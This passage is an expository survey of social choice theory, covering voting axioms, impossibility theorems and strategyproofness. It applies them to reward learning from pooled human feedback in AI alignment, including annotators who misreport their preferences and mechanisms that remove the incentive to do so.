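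IIA does not imply welfarism by itself, but a small addition is enough. Hammond (1996), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, credits the result to Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers and to Sen, who published it in 1977. It states that a rule with an unrestricted domain is strongly neutral if it satisfies IIA and ranks two alternatives equally whenever everyone has the same utility for both. Suppose the utilities for x and y in one profile match those for z and w in another. Construct a third profile in which everyone has those utilities for x and y, the same utility for z as for x, and the same for w as for y. Then x ties with z and y ties with w, so the two pairs must have the same ranking. By IIA, the result carries over to the original profiles. (Some pairs that share alternatives need an extra step.)

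Sen's *On Weights and Measures* (1977) describes conditions of this kind as constraints on information, because they exclude certain facts from judgments of welfare. Someone who thinks rights matter in themselves therefore has a reason to reject one of these conditions, even if each looks harmless.

### Grades instead of rankings

Another approach is to ask people for grades, such as excellent, good, acceptable, poor and terrible. Grades do not show whether the step from good to excellent is as large as the step from poor to acceptable, so they are not cardinal, but they contain more information than a ranking. For example, a voter who grades x good and y acceptable has the same ranking as one who grades x good and y terrible.

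*Median grading* ranks each alternative by its middle grade. With an odd number of voters, three or more, it meets Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. It always produces a ranking because grades have an order. If everyone gives x a higher grade than y, the middle grade of x is also higher. IIA holds because the collective ranking of x and y depends only on their grades. There is no dictator, because if one person grades x above y and everyone else gives them the same two grades reversed, y ranks above x.

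Three voters show how the rule uses the additional information:

| Alternative | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | Excellent | Acceptable | Terrible | Acceptable |
| y | Good | Poor | Good | Good |

Median grading selects y, although voters 1 and 2 prefer x. If voter 1 lowers y from good to poor, the median for y falls to poor and x wins. No voter's ranking has changed, so a rule that uses only rankings cannot distinguish the two profiles.

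Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed median grading into a voting method called *majority judgment*. If two alternatives have the same median grade, the method removes one copy of that grade from each and compares the new medians, repeating this until they differ. An advantage of medians over averages is that a voter who already grades an alternative above its median cannot raise the median by grading it even higher.

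Late in life, Arrow accepted that grading candidates differs from ranking them. In a 2012 interview, he described letting voters sort candidates into three or four classes, from very good to bad, as a possibility "which is not included in my theorem".

Balinski and Laraki require voters to share a common language of grades. Morreau explains in *Grading in Groups* what can go wrong if they do not. Jack has two Bs, while Jill has a B and a D, so Jack looks better. But the lenient Mr Easy gives a B for 60%, while the strict Ms Measly requires 85% for a B and may give a D for 65%. Jack's Bs could be 63% from Easy and 88% from Measly, and Jill could have 89% from Easy and 64% from Measly. Jill would have the higher total, 153 to 151.

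Morreau calls a grading rule *sound* if its ranking is certain to agree with the one we would get by combining the graders' underlying judgments directly. His 2016 theorem concerns graders who might each have any thresholds, independently of one another. Suppose a rule always ranks every pair, respects unanimous grades, and has no dictator over some set of three or more items, which the graders might rank in any way. Then no method of combining the underlying judgments that satisfies IIA makes the rule sound.

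When the thresholds between grades are unknown, grades provide no more information than rankings. If one report gives x an A and y a B, and another gives x a B and y an F, we can choose thresholds that make both reports fit the same underlying judgments. Only the order of x and y is certain, so Arrow's theorem applies again. Sen's result about cardinal utility is similar, because there too the extra information was useless without a common scale.

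However, thresholds are easier to coordinate than utilities. Expert panels can use worked examples, checklists and calibration meetings, and Morreau gives an example of a sound rule for graders who share known thresholds. He doubts that a large electorate could be trained this way, and correcting its ballots afterwards would be tampering. But his theorem covers only the extreme case in which nothing is known about the thresholds, and he suggests that strict and lenient voters might cancel out in a large group. The effect of diversity is hard to predict because, as *The wisdom of collective grading* points out, groups whose members think differently often also understand grades differently.

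## The standard axioms of consensus, fairness and efficiency

Most voting methods, and most methods for training AI systems on human comparisons, use rankings or pairwise choices rather than grades. No such method can meet all of Arrow's conditions, so theorists compare rules using a longer list of axioms, each satisfied by at least one reasonable rule. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) describes these axioms as capturing ideas of consensus, fairness and economic efficiency. Other axioms concern stability and limit how a result may change when ballots change, or when voters or alternatives are added or removed.

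### Consensus

Consensus axioms state what a rule must do when enough voters agree. The weakest is Arrow's unanimity condition, but even an ordinary committee procedure can violate it. Suppose three members rank four proposals:

- Member 1 ranks A over B over C over D.
- Member 2 ranks B over C over D over A.
- Member 3 ranks C over D over A over B.

The chair puts B against C, then the winner against A, then that winner against D. B beats C, A beats B and D beats A, each time by 2–1. The committee adopts D, although all three members prefer C to D.

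*Majority consistency* requires an alternative to win if more than half of the voters rank it first. *Condorcet consistency* requires the Condorcet winner to win if one exists. The second condition is stronger, because an alternative that a majority ranks first beats every other alternative head-to-head and is therefore the Condorcet winner. Borda violates both conditions in the five-voter example, where B wins even though three voters rank A over B over C and only two rank B over C over A.

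*Instant runoff* satisfies majority consistency but not Condorcet consistency. It removes the alternative with the fewest first places from every ballot, and repeats this until one alternative is first on more than half of the ballots. Suppose every voter ranks A second, and B, C and D are each the first choice of a third of the voters. A beats each of the others by two to one, but it has no first places, so it is eliminated in the first round.

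*Pairwise majority consistency* (PMC) applies to the whole ranking. If the pairwise majority results form a ranking, the rule must return it, but if they cycle, PMC requires nothing. Borda violates PMC in the five-voter example too.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, call Condorcet consistency a weaker version of PMC, but neither implies the other. If A beats B, C and D, and those three form a cycle, Condorcet consistency requires A to come first, while PMC places no constraint on the ranking. A rule that puts the Condorcet winner first and lists the rest alphabetically can violate PMC. The paper's first lemma depends on this difference, since it concerns a method of scoring AI responses that satisfies unanimity and PMC but sometimes fails to put the Condorcet winner first.

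### Fairness

The basic fairness axioms are anonymity, which requires a rule to treat all voters equally, and neutrality, which requires it to treat all alternatives equally. Arrow's non-dictatorship condition is much weaker than anonymity. For example, a rule that elects person 1's favourite unless everyone else agrees on a different one has no dictator, but it violates anonymity because it gives person 1 more influence than any other voter.

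There can be good reasons to violate both axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a jury that violates neutrality by requiring more votes to convict than to acquit, because the law presumes innocence. It also describes Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey's argument that when a decision matters more to some people than to others, weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's stake maximizes total utility. Suppose one person would gain 10 units of utility from a proposal and two others would each lose 3. The proposal loses 2–1 under majority rule but wins 10–6 if we weight votes by stake.

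Anonymity does not protect minorities either. Majority rule treats all ballots alike, but if the same 60% of voters agree on every issue, the other 40% never get their way. When a group chooses several alternatives at once, such as the members of a committee, we can require proportional representation. In the usual framework, each voter can approve any number of candidates.

Suppose nine voters elect a committee of three. Six approve A, B and C, and the other three approve only D. If the candidates with the most approvals win, the committee is A, B and C, and a third of the voters have no representative. *Justified representation*, an axiom that Haris Aziz and colleagues proposed in 2015, forbids this. With n voters and k seats, any group of at least n/k voters who all approve the same candidate must include someone who approves a member of the committee. Here n/k is 3, so D must win a seat.

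This is still a weak requirement. Suppose there is also a candidate E whom nobody approves. The committee A, D and E satisfies the axiom, although the group of six is large enough to deserve two seats. *Extended justified representation* rules out this committee. It requires that, for any number ℓ, a group of at least ℓn/k voters who all approve the same ℓ candidates must include someone who approves at least ℓ members of the committee. With ℓ = 2, at least one of the six voters must approve at least two members of the committee.

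### Efficiency before and after a lottery

An alternative is *Pareto efficient* if no other alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. When ballots have no ties, an alternative is inefficient exactly when there is another alternative that every voter prefers to it. Unanimity is therefore an axiom of efficiency as well as consensus, and papers on AI alignment usually call it Pareto optimality.

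Efficiency is more complicated when a rule returns a lottery. A lottery is *ex post* efficient if every alternative it might select is Pareto efficient. It is *ex ante* efficient if no other lottery gives someone a higher expected utility and nobody a lower one. A lottery can be efficient after the draw but inefficient before it, as in this example:

- Voter 1 ranks A over C over B over D.
- Voter 2 ranks B over C over A over D.
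- Voter 3 ranks A over D over B over C.
- Voter 4 ranks B over D over A over C.

A coin toss between C and D is ex post efficient, because no alternative is above C on all four ballots, and none is above D on all four. But it is not ex ante efficient, because all four voters would prefer a coin toss between A and B, whatever their utilities are. For instance, voter 1 prefers A to C and B to D, while voter 2 prefers B to C and A to D.

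Rankings often do not contain enough information to judge ex ante efficiency. Suppose one voter ranks x over z over y and another ranks y over z over x, and each gives their favourite a utility of 1 and their least favourite 0. A coin toss between x and y then has an expected utility of 0.5 for each voter. With these same rankings, both voters prefer z to the coin toss if they give z a utility of 0.8, but prefer the coin toss if they give z 0.3.

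### Stability when ballots, voters or alternatives change

*Monotonicity* requires that a winner still wins if some voters move it up their ballots without reordering the other alternatives. Instant runoff violates this axiom. With three alternatives, it gives the same results as plurality with runoff, which violated monotonicity in the earlier 17-voter example.

*Participation* requires that no voter would get a better result by staying at home than by voting honestly. Theorists call a violation a *no-show paradox*. Suppose twelve people vote by instant runoff:

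- Three rank A over B over C.
- Five rank C over A over B.
- Four rank B over C over A.

A goes out first, and B beats C by 7–5. If two more people vote and rank A over B over C, A and C have five first places each and B has four. B now goes out first, and C beats A by 9–5. The two new voters get their last choice, whereas B, their second choice, would have won if they had not voted.

*Reinforcement* requires that if two groups of voters have at least one winner in common, the merged group elects exactly the common winners. Plurality and Borda satisfy this, because an alternative with the highest score in both groups also has the highest total. Copeland violates it. Suppose the first group has six voters: two rank A over B over C, two rank B over C over A, and two rank C over A over B. Each alternative wins one pairwise contest, so all three tie. In the second group, two voters rank B over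 A over C and one ranks A over B over C, so B wins. Reinforcement therefore requires B alone to win when the groups merge. But among all nine voters, A beats both B and C by 5–4, so Copeland elects A.

*Clones* are alternatives that every voter ranks next to each other, though not necessarily in the same order. *Independence of clones* requires that removing one clone does not change whether one of the clones wins or which other alternatives win. Borda violates this in the five-voter example, where B and C are clones and B beats A only because C is on the ballot.

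Plurality instead harms candidates who have clones. Suppose five of nine voters prefer A to B. If A has a clone and the five split their first-place votes 3–2 between A and the clone, B wins with four. Independence of clones is a fairness axiom as well as a stability axiom, because it prevents a faction from gaining or losing according to how many similar candidates it nominates.

### Axioms that single out a rule

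Kenneth May's theorem singles out majority rule for two alternatives. With an odd number of voters, majority rule never ties, and essentially the same proof shows that it is the only rule that always produces a single winner and satisfies anonymity, neutrality and monotonicity.

The theorem does not determine which voting rule to use with three or more alternatives, since plurality, Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and instant runoff all reduce to majority rule when there are two. Further axioms distinguish these rules.

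A *scoring rule* gives each place on a ballot a fixed number of points and elects the alternative with the highest total. With three alternatives, plurality awards 1, 0 and 0, and Borda awards 2, 1 and 0. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that the scoring rules are the only rules that satisfy anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and *continuity*. Continuity requires that if one group elects x alone, enough copies of that group can outvote any other group. Without continuity, the other three axioms also allow rules that break one scoring rule's ties with another, such as Borda with ties broken by plurality.

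The geometry of profiles explains the result. Anonymity lets us describe a profile by the number of voters who submit each ranking. Reinforcement means that if x wins in two profiles, it also wins when they are combined. The profiles in which x wins therefore form a convex region, and a flat boundary separates it from the region where y wins. On a flat boundary, some weighted sum of the numbers of voters is zero, so each ballot contributes a fixed amount to the comparison between x and y. Neutrality then makes these amounts depend only on the places of x and y on the ballot.

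Young had already shown in 1974 that Borda is the only rule satisfying four axioms. The first two are neutrality and reinforcement. The third requires a lone voter's favourite to win, and the fourth requires all alternatives to tie if every pairwise contest is a tie. Plurality violates the fourth when one voter ranks A over B over C and another ranks C over B over A, because every contest is tied 1–1 but plurality places B below the other two.

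The Kemeny rule follows from a similar list of axioms if the output is a ranking, or several tied rankings, rather than a winner. Reinforcement then requires that if two groups' outputs have any rankings in common, the merged group's output consists of exactly those rankings. Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that Kemeny's rule is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, this form of reinforcement, and a version of Condorcet's principle. Under their version, an alternative cannot be ranked directly below one that it beats by majority, and if two adjacent alternatives tie, swapping them gives another ranking in the output.

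### Axioms that cannot be combined

A rule that satisfies anonymity and neutrality cannot always name a single winner, as the three-voter Condorcet cycle shows. Hervé Moulin proved in 1983 that rules that also respect unanimity must sometimes produce a tie if and only if the number of voters is divisible by at least one whole number from 2 up to the number of alternatives. With three alternatives, this includes electorates of 4, 6 or 9 voters but not 5 or 7. For example, nine voters can divide into three equal groups whose preferences form a cycle.

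Condorcet consistency also conflicts with participation. Moulin proved in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox* (1988) that no rule that always names one winner can satisfy both when there are at least four alternatives and enough voters.

The proof uses the margins in pairwise contests. Suppose a rule satisfies both axioms, and x beats y by 5 votes and loses to no alternative by more than 3. Then y cannot win. If it did, we could add four voters who rank y first and x second. By participation, y would still win, since otherwise one of the new voters would have done better by not voting. But x would now beat every other alternative by at least 1 vote, so Condorcet consistency would require x to win. In general, y cannot win if some x beats it by more than x loses to any other alternative.

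Now consider 15 voters:

- Three rank A over D over C over B.
- Three rank A over D over B over C.
- Five rank D over B over C over A.
- Four rank B over C over A over D.

A beats D by 5 votes and loses to B and C by 3 each, so D cannot win. D beats B and C by 7 each and loses only to A, by 5, so B and C cannot win either. The rule must therefore elect A.

Four more voters arrive, all ranking C over A over B over D. By participation, the new winner must be A or C, because these voters would otherwise have done better by not voting. B now beats C by 5 and never loses by more than 3, so C cannot win. C beats A by 7 and never loses by more than 5, so A cannot win either, and no rule can satisfy both axioms here.

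Moulin's argument needs 25 voters, these 19 and up to six more that we add to rule out an alternative. Felix Brandt, Christian Geist and Dominik Peters later used a SAT solver to reduce the number to 12. For four alternatives and up to 11 voters, the solver found a rule that satisfies both axioms.

*Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes* (Duddy, 2013) examines two particularly bad forms of the no-show paradox, in which casting a ballot makes the voter's first choice lose or last choice win. It proves that every Condorcet-consistent rule produces both forms if there are at least four candidates and ballots may contain ties.

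Condorcet consistency also conflicts with reinforcement. The nine-voter example in which Copeland violates reinforcement proves this for every rule that returns winners. A Condorcet-consistent rule must elect B in the group of three and A when all nine vote. If B is among the winners in the group of six, reinforcement requires B to win the merged election, which is a contradiction. If the group of six elects only A or C, we can rename the alternatives in the group of three to get the same contradiction.

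Supporters of Borda regard the six ballots, which form a balanced cycle, as a tie, so adding them to the other three should change nothing, and B should win. Supporters of Condorcet reply that most of the nine voters prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, so A should win. Kemeny's rule avoids the contradiction because it returns rankings. It returns ABC, BCA and CAB for the six voters and BAC for the other three. The two groups have no ranking in common, so reinforcement does not apply.

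### Six rules compared

The table includes *ranked pairs*, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987 to achieve independence of clones. The method goes through the pairwise majority results from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would create a cycle with those already accepted. The accepted results form the ranking.

All six rules satisfy anonymity and neutrality if we leave ties unbroken. If every voter prefers one alternative to another, none of the rules elects the second.

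| Rule | Majority consistency | Condorcet consistency and PMC | Monotonicity | Participation | Reinforcement | Independence of clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Borda | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kemeny | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | For rankings only | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
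| Instant runoff | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Clones affect Copeland and Kemeny only when majorities cycle. Suppose A beats B by 5 votes, B beats C by 7 and C beats A by 3. Every ranking contradicts at least one of these results. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the smallest total margin, so it overrules C's win over A and ranks A first. If C has a clone that does equally well against A and B, ranking A first means overruling two wins with margins that add up to 6. Overruling A's win over B contradicts a margin of only 5, so B now comes first.

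No rule has "yes" in every column, because Moulin's theorem shows that no rule can satisfy both Condorcet consistency and participation. Kemeny's rule can also be slow to compute. Even with four voters, it is NP-complete to determine whether any ranking has a total distance from the ballots below a given number, and no known method of computing the rule is always fast when there are many alternatives.

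### How much a violation matters

A "no" in the table means that the rule violates the axiom on at least one profile. Whether this is a good reason to reject the rule also depends on how often violations occur and how bad they are.

Some violations are very rare in large groups. With two alternatives and an even number of voters, anonymity and neutrality force a tie whenever the votes divide equally. If people vote at random, the chance of an equal split is 2.5% with 1,000 voters and 0.08% with a million.

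With three voters and three alternatives, 204 profiles have a Condorcet winner. The Condorcet winner gets the highest Borda score in all of them, though in 18 it ties with another alternative. When there are very many voters and a Condorcet winner exists, Borda elects it about 90% of the time, compared with about 76% for plurality. William Gehrlein and Peter Fishburn proved in 1978 that no scoring rule does better than Borda in this respect.

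Violations can be less likely with real preferences than with random ones. Under a Condorcet-consistent rule, a group of voters with identical ballots can get a worse result by voting only if there is no Condorcet winner before they vote or none afterwards. If x is the Condorcet winner without them and y is the Condorcet winner with them, they must have turned a majority for x over y into one for y over x, so they prefer y. Almost all the national elections that Barbaro and Kurella studied had a Condorcet winner, which suggests that this form of the paradox would be rare in those elections. Copeland, Kemeny and ranked pairs would therefore almost always have elected the same candidate.

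In 2019, Felix Brandt, Johannes Hofbauer and Martin Strobel used exact calculations and simulations to estimate how often no-show paradoxes occur. With four alternatives, the chance was below 4% in every model of preferences they considered, except under Copeland's rule. It became much higher as the number of alternatives grew.

Instant runoff can produce a no-show paradox even when there is a Condorcet winner, and this may have happened in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. Bob Kiss beat Kurt Wright in the final round. Andy Montroll was eliminated before then, although one analysis of the ballots suggests that he would have beaten every other candidate head to head. If enough of the Wright supporters who preferred Montroll to Kiss had stayed home, Wright would have been eliminated instead and Montroll would have beaten Kiss. The city later repealed instant runoff.

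How often a violation occurs also depends on what people are ranking. Exact clones are unusual among political candidates, but Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model often gives the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Sensitivity to near-copies is therefore a more serious fault in a method for ranking AI responses than in one for electing political candidates.

It can be more useful to count the pairs of responses on which a reward model violates an axiom than to ask whether it ever does. Nasipuri and colleagues did this for linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features. On a dataset that records each annotator's choices separately, their method produced 16.12% fewer violations than the standard way of fitting such a model. But this figure adds violations of unanimity to violations of majority preference, even though overruling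 every annotator is worse than overruling 51% of them.

Some rules violate an axiom only to a limited extent. Borda can overrule a majority, but it never elects an alternative that loses to every other alternative in pairwise contests. Such an alternative receives fewer than half of the votes in each contest, so its Borda score is below average and it cannot win. Plurality can elect such an alternative, as it did in the earlier example with 21 voters, where A won although 13 voters ranked it last.

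However, the size of the majority whose first choice can lose under Borda grows with the number of alternatives. Suppose a share p of the voters rank A first and B second, and everyone else ranks B first and A last. With m alternatives, each of A's supporters gives A one point more than B, while each opponent gives B m − 1 points more than A, so B scores higher than A whenever p is less than (m − 1)/m. A can lose even if almost two thirds of the voters rank it first when there are three alternatives, and even if almost 90% do when there are ten.

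Experts who know all these results still disagree about which violations they can accept. At a 2010 workshop on voting procedures, 22 participants used approval voting, in which each voter can approve any number of options, to vote on the best way for a town to elect its mayor. Approval voting itself received approval from 68%, instant runoff from 45%, Copeland from 41% and Kemeny from 36%. Nobody approved of plurality. Some theorists object that instant runoff violates monotonicity but would still accept it to get rid of plurality.

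## Strategic misreporting and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Most of the axioms so far are stated as if ballots show voters' true rankings, but a voter who knows the rule can sometimes get a better result by lying. A rule that names a single winner is *strategyproof* if a voter can never get a winner they prefer by casting a false ballot instead of an honest one, whatever their true ranking is and whatever ballots the others cast.

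Borda is not strategyproof. In the five-voter example, B beats A by 7 points to 6. If one of the three voters who rank A over B over C reports A over C over B instead, A and B tie at 6. If two of them do this, A wins with 6 points to B's 5 and C's 4. A's score doesn't change because these voters still rank A first.

A single false ballot can be enough to elect A, whichever way ties are broken. If ties go to A, the first false ballot already elects A. If ties go to B, suppose that one of A's supporters sincerely ranks A over C over B. Honest ballots then produce a 6–6 tie, which B wins, and either of A's other two supporters can elect A by reporting the same ranking.

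### The theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that under almost every voting rule, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose that finitely many voters submit strict rankings, that the rule names exactly one winner for every possible profile, and that at least three alternatives can win. If the rule is strategyproof, it has a dictator, meaning one voter whose favourite among the alternatives that can win always wins.

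The theorem depends on its condition about three alternatives. With two alternatives and an odd number of voters, majority rule is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. We can extend this rule to longer ballots by picking two alternatives in advance and ignoring the rest. Such a rule, which theorists call a *duple*, is still strategyproof, but it cannot elect a third alternative even if every voter ranks it first.

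### From a strategyproof rule to Arrow's conditions

One way to prove the theorem is to turn a strategyproof choice rule into a ranking rule that meets Arrow's conditions. We can assume that every alternative can win, since deleting those that cannot doesn't affect the result.

Step 1. Suppose x wins, and the voters then change their ballots without moving x below anything it was above. Then x still wins. To see why, change one ballot at a time, and suppose one change makes y win instead of x. The old ballot must rank x above y, since otherwise a voter whose true ranking is the old ballot would get a better result by submitting the new one. So the new ballot also ranks x above y. But then a voter whose true ranking is the new ballot would get a better result by submitting the old one, which contradicts strategy-proofness.

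Step 2 shows that if every voter ranks the members of some set above everything else, the winner belongs to that set. Suppose an outsider z wins, and move some member x to the top of every ballot. By step 1, z still wins, because z was already below x on every ballot. But x wins on some profile, and moving from that profile to the new one never lowers x below anything, so x must also win on the new profile, which contradicts z winning there.

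Step 3. To rank x against y, move both to the top of every ballot, keeping their order on each one. By step 2 the winner is x or y, and we rank it above the other. Doing this for every pair gives a collective preference that meets Arrow's conditions:

- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers x to y, x is now first on every ballot, so it wins by step 2.
- *IIA*: if two profiles agree on x against y, the rearranged ballots differ only in the order of the alternatives below them. By step 1, this cannot change the winner.
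- *Transitivity*: suppose the preference contains a cycle of x, y and z. Move all three to the top of every ballot, keeping their order. One of them wins, say x. In the cycle, one of the other two ranks above x. Move the remaining one down to third place on every ballot. By step 1, x still wins, so x ranks above the alternative that was supposed to rank above it.

Arrow's theorem also holds for strict ballots, so this ranking rule has a dictator, who also dictates the original choice. Suppose x wins although the dictator prefers y. If we move x and y to the top of every ballot, x still wins by step 1, so the collective ranking puts x above y, which contradicts the dictator's preference.

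### Medians and random dictators

The theorem assumes that voters may have any ranking. When preferences are single-peaked, choosing the median favourite is strategyproof. In the earlier budget example, five people's favourites are 10, 10, 20, 40 and 40, so the median is 20. Someone who wants 40 can change the median only by reporting a figure below 20, which moves it further from 40. The average, 24, is easy to manipulate, because the person who wants 20 can get exactly that by reporting 0.

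Moulin proved in 1980 that rules other than the median are also strategyproof. Every strategyproof rule that treats voters alike and uses only their favourites takes the median of those favourites and a set of phantom votes fixed in advance.

Voting rules can also achieve strategyproofness by using chance. Such a lottery rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by lying, whatever utilities are consistent with their ranking. A *random dictatorship* draws one voter with fixed probabilities and elects that voter's favourite. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its first choice wins, so voters have no reason to lie. With equal probabilities, every voter also has the same influence. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with at least three alternatives, random dictatorships are the only strategyproof lottery rules that elect an alternative whenever every voter ranks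 it first.

The cost is that random dictatorship ignores everything below first place. Suppose 100 voters have 100 different favourites, and all of them rank the same compromise second. If each voter's utility is 1 for their favourite, 0.9 for the compromise and 0 for the rest, the compromise gives everyone 0.9. Random dictatorship never selects it, and gives each voter an expected utility of only 0.01. (Other lottery rules, such as maximal lotteries, use more of the ballot but are not strategyproof.)

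### Lies that are hard to compute

Some computer scientists hoped that lies that help a voter might be too hard to find. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed in 1989 that under plurality, Borda or Copeland, a single voter who knows the other ballots can easily find such a lie if one exists. To elect a given alternative, the voter ranks it first and fills each later place with any alternative that will not overtake it. But the three also showed that finding such a ballot is NP-complete under a variant of Copeland, and Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for instant runoff in 1991.

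These results describe the worst case and apply only when there are many alternatives. With four alternatives, a voter can try all 24 rankings. When Toby Walsh ran experiments on instant runoff in 2010, his program could almost always find a successful lie quickly or prove that there was none. Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz proved in 2012 that, when ballots are random, guessing can find a successful lie without an exponentially long search, unless the rule is close to one that cannot be manipulated. The chance that a random lie succeeds shrinks no faster than an inverse polynomial in the numbers of voters and alternatives.

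Manipulators may not need exact calculations either. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used real voting data to simulate attacks on a public ranking of language models, and found that a simple rule of thumb moved many models up.

### Exaggeration in pooled feedback

An and Du (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that reward learning from pooled comparisons often acts like the Borda rule, even when developers did not mean to choose a voting rule. Suppose the five voters are annotators who compare every pair of three AI responses. If two of A's supporters falsely say that C is better than B, B's average support falls from 70% to 50%, and A's 60% becomes the highest score.

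Annotators can also exaggerate when developers collect each group's rewards separately and add them. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies groups that each report their size and a reward for every response. The provider maximises the total expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Rewards cannot be negative, and every group's rewards must have the same maximum or the same sum, so a group cannot multiply all its rewards by ten. But a group whose true rewards are all positive and not all equal can always gain by understating the reward for its least favourite response.

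For example, suppose two groups of equal size value two responses at 1 and 0.5, in opposite orders, and the initial model produces each response half of the time. Honest reports leave the model unchanged, and each group expects a reward of 0.75. If the first group instead claims its second choice is worth 0, then with a standard penalty (KL divergence with weight 0.5) the model produces that group's favourite 73% of the time. The first group's true expected reward rises to 0.87 and the second group's falls to 0.63.

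Sun and colleagues prove that payments can remove this incentive. Each group pays the amount by which its participation reduces the objective for everyone else. In the example, lying raises the first group's payment from 0.06 to 0.23, and this increase is larger than the group's gain from the lie. If the rewards that the provider uses differ from the reported ones by at most ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by lying. But calculating exact payments requires an extra training run for each group. They tested the scheme on Llama 2 7B, using one reward model for harmlessness and another for humour to represent two groups. Without payments, a group could gain by overstating its size or its disagreement with the other group, but it did best by reporting honestly when payments were used.

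### What is possible without payments

Charging annotators for their opinions is rarely practical. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) consider training without payments, and assume that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features. In one example, response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). Annotator 1 cares only about the first feature and annotator 2 only about the second. The total reward is 1 for a and 3/4 for b, so if both annotators report honestly, a system that maximizes the total chooses a, and annotator 1 gets 1/2. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the reported total for a falls to 1/2. The system then chooses b, and annotator 1 gets 3/4.

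A strategyproof method would prevent this, but it can lose much of the total reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward in the worst case. The bad case resembles the example with 100 voters, in that each annotator has a different favourite and values a shared second choice almost as much. A dictatorial method picks one annotator's favourite, which satisfies only that annotator, even though the shared second choice would satisfy all k almost as well. Gibbard's work on lotteries extends the bound to methods that use chance.

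To get around this limit, the paper's method estimates each annotator's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under pessimistic assumptions about the remaining uncertainty. This requires that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others. If the estimates are exact, no annotator gains by lying. With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the possible gain from lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), provided the comparisons cover the range of possible policies.

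The paper's guarantee about total reward also requires the median weight to be close to the average, which is not always true. Suppose 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of −0.1 and the other 40% give it +1. The average is +0.34 but the median is −0.1, so the method pushes the model in the wrong direction, and recruiting more annotators does not help.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features. They treat a deployed model as making a series of choices between two options, and measure each person's average utility from those choices. A separate vote can settle each choice, as long as extra support for an option never makes it less likely to win. Such a rule is strategyproof because it counts only which option each person prefers, not how strongly,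 and a lie about one choice doesn't affect the others. The rule need not be a random dictatorship, because Gibbard's 1977 theorem assumes a wider range of preferences than this model allows.

The paper's main example is random dictatorship, which answers each question as a randomly drawn person would. A single fixed model can give each person the same expected utility as random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as we like, because its responses are random. But random dictatorship can lose an unlimited amount of total utility. If nine people prefer x by 1 unit each and a tenth person prefers y by 100, it chooses x 90% of the time.

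Wojtowicz and colleagues found that losses were limited in four datasets of real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI responses. For the AI responses, they estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators. Some annotators were worse off than if the model had chosen at random, but this was also true under standard RLHF and under the policy with the highest total utility.

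The same paper proves that standard RLHF is strategyproof under certain conditions. Annotators must always choose the response they prefer, without random error, and the model must face the same distribution of paired choices in use as in training. Under these conditions, the model still has to choose between B and C, so an annotator who lies about that pair gets C more often despite preferring B. The five-annotator example differs because its system produces the response with the highest score, so a lie about B and C can help A. Developers usually train language models to produce high-scoring responses, so the incentive to lie remains.

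### Evidence of strategic feedback

These three papers prove that annotators can benefit from lying, simulate such lying, or calculate the effects of different rules on recorded preferences. None of them reports observing annotators lie, and the closest behavioural evidence comes from other settings.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised experiment in which 750 people used a music player. Participants told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. People also behaved differently when they expected personal recommendations afterwards. In a survey, nearly half said that they adapted their behaviour on real platforms, and some ignored content they liked to avoid seeing too much of it. However, these people were trying to improve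 their own recommendations rather than outvote anyone.

People also change their behaviour when they train an AI that others may encounter. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and stakes of $1 to $6, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants who knew they were training an AI changed their decisions to teach it the behaviour they wanted.

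They may not have been calculating their own advantage. In three later experiments, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, found that participants rejected unfair offers even though accepting them would have earned more money, both immediately and in a later session with the trained AI. The paper attributes this to intuition rather than deliberation. A strategyproof method removes the reward for lying, but it may not change the behaviour of people who were not seeking it.

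## Reward learning as a voting rule

Annotators who answer honestly can still disagree, and in RLHF, fitting the reward model settles their disagreements. The usual fitting method comes from statistics rather than voting theory, but under ideal conditions it ranks responses in the same order as the Borda rule.

### From comparisons to a policy

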